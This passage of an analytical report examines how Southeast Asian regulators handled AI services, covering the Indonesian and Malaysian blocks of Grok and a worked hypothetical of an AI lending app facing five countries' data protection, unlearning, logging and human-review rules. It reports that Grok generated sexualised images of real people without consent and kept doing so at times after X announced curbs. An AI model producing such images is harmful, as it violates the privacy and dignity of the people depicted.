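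Malaysia also had a newer law, the Online Safety Act 2025, which had come into force on 1 January. According to the Malaysian law firm LHAG (2026), the Act places enforceable duties on licensed providers to manage harmful content. But it applied only to platforms with more than eight million users in Malaysia, and X had fewer. Malay Mail (2026) reports that the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, promised to review the threshold because harm can start on a small platform and spread elsewhere.

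TechTRP's *MCMC Wants To Sue X Over Failure To Ensure User Safety* (2026) found that Malaysia's block made Grok's own website inaccessible, but that people could still use the chatbot through X, where much of the abuse was happening. The block seems to have put pressure on the company more than it kept people from using Grok.

### What X changed

On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. DW reports that this applied to paying subscribers too, and that X had begun to block some image generation based on the user's location. The two Asian blocks were only part of the reason for these changes, since the backlash was international by then and Britain's media regulator was investigating X.

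Malaysia required effective safeguards, particularly for women and children, before it would restore access. X's representatives met Fahmi on 21 January, and MCMC lifted the restriction two days later after reviewing X's documents and verifying that several measures worked. In Indonesia, X committed in writing to strengthen technical protection, restrict some features and have a procedure for incidents, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok*. The ministry began restoring access at the start of February, on the condition that it could keep testing these measures and block Grok again if they failed.

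On 3 February, Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that nine of its journalists had tested Grok after the changes, and that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of people even when the journalists warned that the subjects did not consent. The tests show that X's announcement did not reliably describe what Grok would do, but they do not prove that the safeguards had failed in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, because some of X's limits depended on location.

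### The absence of data protection law

Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia seems to have used its data protection statute against Grok. Sabar came closest by describing the manipulated photos as a threat to privacy and to people's control over their own image, but the ministry blocked the service under the content rule.

A recognisable photo of a woman is personal data, and so is a fake nude that people will take to be her. In the same week, Hong Kong's privacy regulator contacted the company and reminded people that they must follow the territory's data protection ordinance when they give personal data to a chatbot to generate content (PCPD, 2026).

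There were practical reasons to choose another law. Malaysia's Act reaches a foreign company only if it is established in Malaysia or uses equipment there to process data, and X could have disputed that it met either condition. Both countries' data statutes also exempt individuals' personal or household activities, so a man who made such an image of a colleague and kept it to himself might claim the exemption, though it would not protect the company. And a sexualised image of an invented child concerns no identifiable person, so a data protection order could not have covered everything Grok was producing.

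Content rules address whether an image is obscene. Under data protection law, a regulator could also have asked what lawful basis xAI had for processing a stranger's photo at all, and whether it kept the photo afterwards or trained on it. Nobody seems to have asked xAI those questions in either country.

### Speed, design and evidence

| Case | Action | Legal basis | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| World in Indonesia | Suspended 4 May 2025; suspension upheld 16 June | Registration rules, then data protection law | Public reports, technical audit, company's own figures |
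| World in Thailand | Ordered to stop and delete, 24 November 2025 | Data protection Act | Inspection, expert analysis |
| Grok in Indonesia | Blocked 10 January 2026; conditional restoration from 1 February | Ministerial regulation on electronic systems | Initial review of safeguards |
| Grok in Malaysia | Blocked 11 to 23 January 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act | X's replies to two notices; complaints |

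Regulators acted much faster under communications rules than under data protection law. Malaysia blocked Grok eight days after its first notice, and Indonesia blocked it three days after announcing its initial findings. Thailand's regulator ordered World to halt more than six months after noting the risks, and people could presumably still have their irises scanned for most of that time. Indonesia also moved quickly against World, but only because it suspended World's registration before completing its data protection audit six weeks later.

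Part of the difference lies in what the authorities had to prove. Anyone could see that Grok had produced an obscene image, but to judge World, the Thai regulator had to find out what people understood when they consented and what the system did with their scans. A data regulator could reasonably pause a service for a few weeks on preliminary evidence, as Indonesia did, and order permanent deletion only after a full investigation.

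MCMC addressed design most directly, by rejecting a safeguard that relied on victims' complaints. Its block was crude because it also cut off people who used Grok for homework, but it ended with a change in what the model would generate. The orders against World dealt with the payment for iris scans, the purpose of collecting them and the stored data. Indonesia's conditions would also require new procedures to keep children out.

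The evidence against Grok was thinner. Fahmi told parliament that MCMC had recorded 17 reports or complaints. These show that the problem existed, but not how often Grok refused such requests before or after X's changes. Both governments could have run a test like Reuters' and published the failure rate before unblocking Grok.

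## One AI lending service in five countries

A hypothetical company makes small loans through an app in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Vietnam. It fine-tunes a language model on old repayment records and customer chats, runs the model on a host abroad and keeps logs for 12 months. The model rejects some applicants without anyone reading their applications. A real lender could build this system today. The company receives 100,000 applications a year in each country.

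Banking and consumer credit rules would apply as well, but the data protection rules alone make it hard to run the same system everywhere.

### Training on old borrowers' records

The lender collected the repayment records to manage loans and the chats to answer questions. Training a model to assess new applicants is a new purpose, and the five countries differ on what the lender needs before it can reuse the data.

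| Country | Likely basis for reusing old records | If a customer withdraws consent | If a customer asks for erasure after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Business improvement exception | The lender may continue under the exception | No right to erasure; wrong data should come out before the next training run |
| Malaysia | Fresh consent | Stop processing on written notice | No separate right to erasure; the lender must delete data it no longer needs |
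| Thailand | Legitimate interests if the original notice covered training; otherwise fresh consent | Stop, unless another basis applies | A right to erasure; draft guidelines extend it to trained models where feasible |
| Indonesia | Legitimate interests if the original purpose covered training | Stop within 72 hours | A right to erasure; the Law does not mention trained models |
| Vietnam | Fresh consent | Stop within 15 days, or 20 if the host must also stop | A right to deletion; the lender must tell the person if it cannot delete |

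In Singapore the lender can probably train its model on every borrower it has ever had, but in Vietnam it has to write to them all for consent, and those who agree will not be typical. Suppose it writes to 200,000 former borrowers, of whom 10% defaulted. If 20% of those who repaid agree and only 5% of those who defaulted do, the lender gets records of 36,000 repaid loans and 1,000 defaults. Defaults then make up 2.7% of the training data instead of 10%. The lender can correct for this statistically because it knows the true default rate, but it still has only 1,000 defaults to learn from, so a consent rule that protects past borrowers can make the model less accurate for new ones.

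If the lender filled the gap with records from Singapore, a model trained on salaried workers there could easily misjudge a Vietnamese market trader whose income triples before the lunar new year. Vietnamese law would still require the lender to get each applicant's consent before scoring her.

The chats are a bigger legal problem than the repayment records. Borrowers explain late payments by describing illnesses, divorces and relatives' debts, so the chats contain sensitive data about people who never dealt with the lender. In Malaysia and Thailand, the lender would normally need explicit consent from a borrower's father before training on a description of his stroke, and it cannot realistically get that consent. It would do better to leave the chats out of training, or to extract a few facts from them, such as the date a borrower expects to be paid.

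### Deleting one borrower from the model

A borrower in Surabaya asks the lender to erase her data a month after the model was trained on it. The lender can easily find and delete her database entries, but removing her influence on the model is harder, because training on her records adjusted many of the same parameters as training on everyone else's, and no group of parameters reflects her data alone.

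The surest method is to train the model again without her records. The lender only fine-tuned an existing model, so it can discard its own version, go back to the original and repeat the fine-tuning without them. This costs far less than retraining the whole model from scratch, which *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on removing data from language models, calls infeasible for models with tens of billions of parameters. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) estimates that retraining from scratch may take millions of dollars and weeks of work.

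The lender could not repeat the fine-tuning for every request within Indonesia's 72-hour limit, but it could do so once a month for everyone who had asked. It should stop using her records immediately and tell her when the next version of the model is due. It is uncertain whether Indonesian law allows this delay. Repeating the fine-tuning also does not affect any data about her that the original model's developer may have scraped.

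To retrain the model without one borrower's data, the lender has to keep every other borrower's training records, although data minimisation would favour deleting them once training is over. *Unlearning Imperative* mentions a method from the University of California, Riverside, that removes data without access to the original training set. If such methods worked reliably on large language models, the lender could delete its training records sooner.

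That method is a form of machine unlearning, but unlearned models often still hold the data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reviews several studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. The translation result matters to a lender in five countries, because a model that reveals nothing about the borrower when asked in Indonesian might still reveal her data when asked in English.

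Forgotten data can also come back when a company compresses the model through quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. Companies often do this to reduce running costs. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an open model with eight billion parameters. Models that passed an audit at 16-bit precision produced the forgotten content again after compression to 4 bits, but not after compression to 8 bits. No method combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression.

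*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains the effect with arithmetic. In a model of this size, unlearning changes each parameter by roughly 0.000001. The 4-bit format can only store values about 0.00084 apart, more than 800 times that change, so almost every altered parameter rounds back to its old value.

The paper proposes changing only the parameters that hold the unwanted fact, which relies on finding the right ones. If these are *c* of the model's *d* parameters, each one can change by √(*d*/*c*) times as much. For a fact that depended on 8,000 parameters out of eight billion, each change would be 1,000 times larger, or about 0.001, which is enough to survive the rounding.

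Compression may be a solvable problem. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that forgetting can survive compression substantially better while the model remains about as useful. Proving that the data are gone is harder. *Unlearning in LLMs* notes that differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect a result, gives weaker guarantees in very large models. The survey also finds little agreement on how to apply a right to be forgotten to these models.

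Under Thailand's draft guideline, companies should remove data from a model where technically feasible. Its effect therefore depends heavily on who decides what is feasible. For a fine-tuned model, the regulator could reasonably insist on periodic retraining. If a company relies on unlearning instead, the regulator should test the compressed version that customers use.

The lender can avoid most of this trouble by keeping facts about individuals out of the model. It could fine-tune on records without names or free text, and store each borrower's history in a database that the model reads when she applies. Erasing her history would then mostly mean deleting a database entry. Her anonymous repayment pattern would still have influenced the model slightly, but the model would be much less likely to reveal anything about her.

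The lender should also avoid training one model on all five countries' records. Otherwise, granting the Surabaya borrower's request would mean retraining the system that also assesses applicants in Bangkok. The lender could instead train a separate adapter for each country, a small set of extra parameters added to an unchanged model, and retrain only the Indonesian adapter.

### What the host keeps

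The lender's choice of host affects where its customers' messages go and how long copies are kept. Three large providers promise in their published terms not to train on business customers' data without permission. The terms below applied in November 2026, except for Anthropic's general retention periods, which come from a June version.

| Provider | Usual retention of prompts and answers | Longer retention | Location |
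|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Where law requires it or to prevent harm | Can store in Singapore; no guarantee of processing there |
| Anthropic | Deletion within 30 days; at least 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models | Up to two years for flagged content and seven for safety scores | Stores in the United States; processes there or worldwide |
| Google Cloud, for most of its own models | Caches for up to 24 hours | Up to 90 days for flagged prompts | Can store in Singapore; processing there depends on the model |

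OpenAI lets approved customers store content in Singapore, but it may process that content, and temporarily store it, in other countries. A Thai applicant's message could thus pass through a third country that the lender's transfer assessment did not cover. Google Cloud's regional endpoints keep processing in a chosen area for the models that support them. Its global endpoint does not come with that commitment, so a programmer who uses the wrong endpoint in the code could change which countries receive the data.

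Anthropic's *Data residency* lists only two settings for where data is processed, the United States or anywhere. Choosing the United States costs 10% more on recent models, but the lender then knows which country to assess. A lender that wanted to keep everything in Southeast Asia could not use Anthropic's own platform.

Data retention also depends on which model the lender chooses. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a 30-day minimum retention period for the company's most capable models, with a temporary exception for eligible customers. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes similar logging of every prompt and response when customers use certain Anthropic and OpenAI models through Google. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the customer must also let Google share the data with Anthropic. The lender would then have to disclose Anthropic as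 a second recipient in its Vietnamese transfer file, even though its contract is with Google.

The exceptions for flagged content can make the lender's own promises untrue. Suppose its privacy notice tells borrowers that chats are deleted after 12 months. According to *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its classifiers flag it as a breach of the usage policy. A borrower's threat against a debt collector might be flagged this way. Anthropic's *API and data retention* applies the same exception to customers with a zero-retention agreement, so the lender's notice should mention it even if the lender has such an agreement.

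Fine-tuning leaves further copies. OpenAI keeps uploaded training files and the data from fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, and it does not offer zero retention for either. If the lender deletes the Surabaya borrower's data from its own database but leaves the training file at OpenAI, it has not finished erasing her data.

### A year of logs

The providers will usually have deleted their logs by the time a borrower complains in month five, so the lender needs to keep its own. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) both argue that some misuse becomes visible only across many interactions. For example, a fraud ring might submit 300 loan applications with slightly different salaries to find the model's cut-off. Each application would look ordinary on its own, so the lender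 would need stored records to see the pattern.

The argument is sound, but neither company says how many attacks longer retention has caught, so a lender has to judge the right period for itself. Unfair lending can take longer to notice than fraud, because rejected applicants don't know how the lender treated other applicants.

Data protection law requires the lender to justify how long it keeps the log by the purpose of keeping it. None of the five statutes sets a maximum in months for this kind of log. Twelve months is easiest to justify in Vietnam, where financial companies must log all their processing of personal data and review their compliance every year. Thailand's draft AI act would require six months for high-risk systems, which may not include lending. In the other three countries, the lender could point to the time it takes for complaints to arrive, but it would need a separate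 reason for keeping each type of data. For example, the need to investigate a wrong rejection is not a reason to keep a customer's account of her miscarriage for a year.

An example makes it easier to judge what the lender would lose by keeping less data. Suppose an update in March causes the model to classify *kerja harian*, Indonesian for day labour, as unemployment. The model wrongly rejects 900 people before a consumer group notices in September.

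With full logs, investigators can find every affected application, run it through both versions of the model and confirm the cause within days. But the lender also holds a year of everyone's chats, which a thief could steal or an employee could read without good reason. In Singapore, a customer who requests her data can expect the search to cover data held by the host, since Rahmat Lim & Partners explain that data passed to an intermediary remain under the organisation's control. Full logs make it easier to answer such requests completely but give the lender more material to search.

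Redacted logs work well for this incident because a filter that removes names, phone numbers and addresses leaves *kerja harian* in place. They would work badly if the update had instead marked down applicants from one poor district of Jakarta, because the filter would have removed the district along with the address. The lender could replace each district with a consistent code, such as "District 17", so that investigators could see that applicants from that district were doing unusually badly. These codes protect people less than complete removal, and the log remains personal data as long as the lender can reverse them. Removing too much would also prevent the lender from finding a borrower's entry when she asked to see it.

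Storing each country's log locally keeps all the detail but slows the investigation, because an engineer in Singapore who opens the Indonesian log is making a cross-border transfer. The lender would need someone in Jakarta to run the search, or software that runs the same query in each country and returns only totals. The lender could also miss a fraud ring that applied from the same phone in Malaysia and Singapore, since neither country's log would look suspicious alone. Storing the log in Jakarta also does not undo the transfer made when the foreign host processed the application.

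Anthropic and OpenAI are both introducing systems that monitor for misuse while the logs stay in storage the customer controls. These systems would help the lender deal with the copies the host keeps. Anthropic planned a phased release from autumn 2026, so the lender should check that it can get the service before relying on it. It should also check which country its cloud storage is in, because customer-controlled storage can still be abroad.

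A mix of these would lose less than any one alone. The lender could keep a structured record of every application in the applicant's country for 12 months, listing the facts the model used, its score, the cut-off, the model version and what any reviewer did. It could delete the chat text after about 90 days unless the applicant had contested the decision.

In September, investigators would then have the structured record of all 900 people, each wrongly marked as unemployed. If the rejections were spread evenly over the six months, they would also have the chats of about 450 people rejected in the last 90 days, more than enough to spot the phrase. Of the 450 rejected earlier, they would have the chats only of those who had contested the decision, or 18 people at a rate of 4%. To confirm the error in the other 432 cases, they would have to ask those applicants about their work again. That is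 a real loss, but most people would probably rather answer one more question than have the lender keep their conversations for a year.

### Notice, explanation and human review

One of the 900, a woman who unloads trucks, would have different options depending on where she applied.

| Country | Notice | Explanation | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The lender's purposes where it relies on consent; its policies on request | General logic of the system, mostly encouraged | Not required |
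| Malaysia | Written notice that covers automated decisions | Types of decision, reasons and consequences in general terms | Advised |
| Thailand | The lender's purposes | Lenders should be able to explain scores (draft) | People should oversee rejections (draft) |
| Indonesia | The lender's purposes | A record of how it processed her data, on request | A right to object; the Law does not specify what follows |
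| Vietnam | Notice of automated processing | How the algorithm works and affects her | A right to opt out; no duty to assess her by hand |

No country clearly requires the lender to have a person decide her case again. A general explanation would not help her much. She might learn that employment status affects the score, which she could have guessed, but not that the model had scored her as unemployed. With the structured record, the lender could tell her this in one sentence, and she could correct the error. None of the five statutes expressly requires the lender to tell her, though she might be able to work it out from the data she receives through an access request.

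The lender can easily standardise its privacy notice. A notice that covers what Malaysia and Vietnam require would mostly meet the other three countries' requirements, once the lender had translated it and described people's rights under each country's law.

Human review adds a small cost. Of 100,000 applications in one country, the lender rejects 30,000. If 4% of the rejected applicants contest the decision, the lender has 1,200 cases to review. At 30 minutes each, they take 600 hours, about a third of one employee's working year. At the same volume in all five countries, review would take 3,000 hours a year, the work of fewer than two full-time employees.

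The total review time depends mostly on how many applicants contest their rejections. If a consumer campaign raised the share to 20%, each country would need 3,000 hours of review, and reviewing all 30,000 rejections would take 15,000 hours. A lender can also keep the number of contests low by hiding the form, so a low contest rate is not evidence that applicants are satisfied.

Applicants who opt out in Vietnam could take up more of the lender's time than the contested cases. If 2% of applicants there opted out and the lender assessed them by hand, it would have 2,000 extra cases, which would take 1,000 hours. The lender might prefer to refuse loans to these applicants, which the decree does not clearly prevent. The AI Law's separate duty of human control may not apply, because small loans may fall below the State Bank's threshold.

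### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

These hours are worth paying for only if reviewers notice when the model is wrong, and the older evidence on this is discouraging. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which seeing an algorithm's risk score did not make people's decisions about pretrial cases more accurate. In some conditions, it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. In a 2020 study the book also cites, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

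*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a better result from an experiment on debt cases. It tested a tool that helps people check whether a creditor has met the requirements for winning a case that the debtor did not answer. With the tool, reviewers were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and spent over 25% less time on each requirement. They made 48% fewer mistakes about the debtor's address and 62% fewer about the balance when the creditor wrote off the debt. If the lender's reviewers saved as much time, the 600 hours would fall to about 450.

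That experiment measured whether AI could help people check documents, but not whether they would overrule a model that had already rejected someone. The woman who unloads trucks needs a reviewer who will do that. Recent experiments on that question are scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most work on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. So nobody can say with much confidence how many of the lender's 1,200 reviews would correct a mistake.

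The two kinds of result still suggest that people do worse when they begin with the machine's conclusion and better when a tool helps them examine the evidence. The lender could therefore show its reviewer the application and payslips first, ask for a provisional decision, and only then reveal the model's score. It could also use AI to point to the relevant line of a payslip without recommending an outcome. These are reasonable inferences from pretrial, medical and debt cases, but the lender should test them on its own staff by mixing in applications with known errors.

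According to Rajah & Tann Asia, Malaysia's guideline advises that reviewers be "proactive, purposeful, authoritative and competent". Authority is the easiest of these to check. If reviewers have not overturned any rejections in six months, either the model is very good or they do not feel free to disagree with it. Their response to the planted errors would show which explanation is right.

Reviewers can correct only the cases they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues, partly from a small experiment with one model and one task, that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. The experiment did not observe reviewers' decisions. If, for example, 5% of the lender's rejections in one country are mistakes, it wrongly rejects 1,500 applicants. If they contest as often as other rejected applicants, 60 of the mistakes reach a reviewer and 1,440 do not.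 If they are five times as likely to contest, 1,200 mistakes still go unreviewed.

The lender should therefore also review a random sample of rejections that nobody contested. Reviewing 600 would take 300 hours per country and, at that error rate, find about 30 mistakes. This would let the lender estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points, and could have exposed the *kerja harian* fault months before September. The review would mainly find clear errors such as a misread payslip, because reviewers cannot know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan she never received.

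### The strictest rules together

| Stage | Strictest rule for the lender | Country | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing old records | Consent for each purpose, with few other grounds | Vietnam | In force |
| Withdrawal of consent | Stop processing within 72 hours | Indonesia | In force |
| Erasure from the model | Remove the data where technically feasible | Thailand | Draft guideline |
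| Processing abroad | File an assessment with the ministry within 60 days | Vietnam | In force |
| Logging | Log all processing and review compliance every year | Vietnam | In force |
| Notice and explanation | Explain how the algorithm works and offer an opt-out | Vietnam | In force |
| Challenging a decision | A right to object to solely automated decisions | Indonesia | In force, but no agency yet |
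| Human review | People should oversee loan rejections | Thailand | Draft guideline |

The lender could follow every rule in this table in all five countries. Its staff would then have one procedure to learn, and it would have little to change if Malaysia or Singapore later tightened its law. But it would have to ask all its old borrowers for consent. In Singapore, it would lose most of its training data by doing so, without any legal need, and would have the same shortage of defaults to train on as in Vietnam. Some of the rules also cannot usefully be extended to other countries, since a file at a ministry in Hanoi does not benefit anyone in Jakarta.

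With five separate systems, the lender could do everything each country's law allows. But it would have five models to test and would probably test each one less. An engineer who fixed the *kerja harian* fault in the Indonesian system might never check whether the Malaysian system misread the same words, which mean the same thing in Malay. The woman who unloads trucks would get a review in the country with the strictest rules and a form letter elsewhere, although the extra reviews cost the lender less than two salaries.

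One regional design is better, provided that the lender keeps training data and logs separate for each country. The countries would share the underlying model, the notice, the log format, the tests and the right to a human review. Each would have its own log store and its own adapter, trained on records that the lender may lawfully use there. The lender would also need the transfer file for Vietnam. If a borrower withdrew consent, the lender would retrain only that country's adapter. Investigators who found a fault in one country could run the same search on the logs of the other four.

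The main risk of a shared model is that one bad update could harm applicants in all five countries on the same day. The lender can reduce that risk by releasing each update in one country first and reading a sample of its rejections there before releasing it in the others. It would still need to test the update in every language its customers use, because a trial in Thailand would not have revealed the problem with *kerja harian*.
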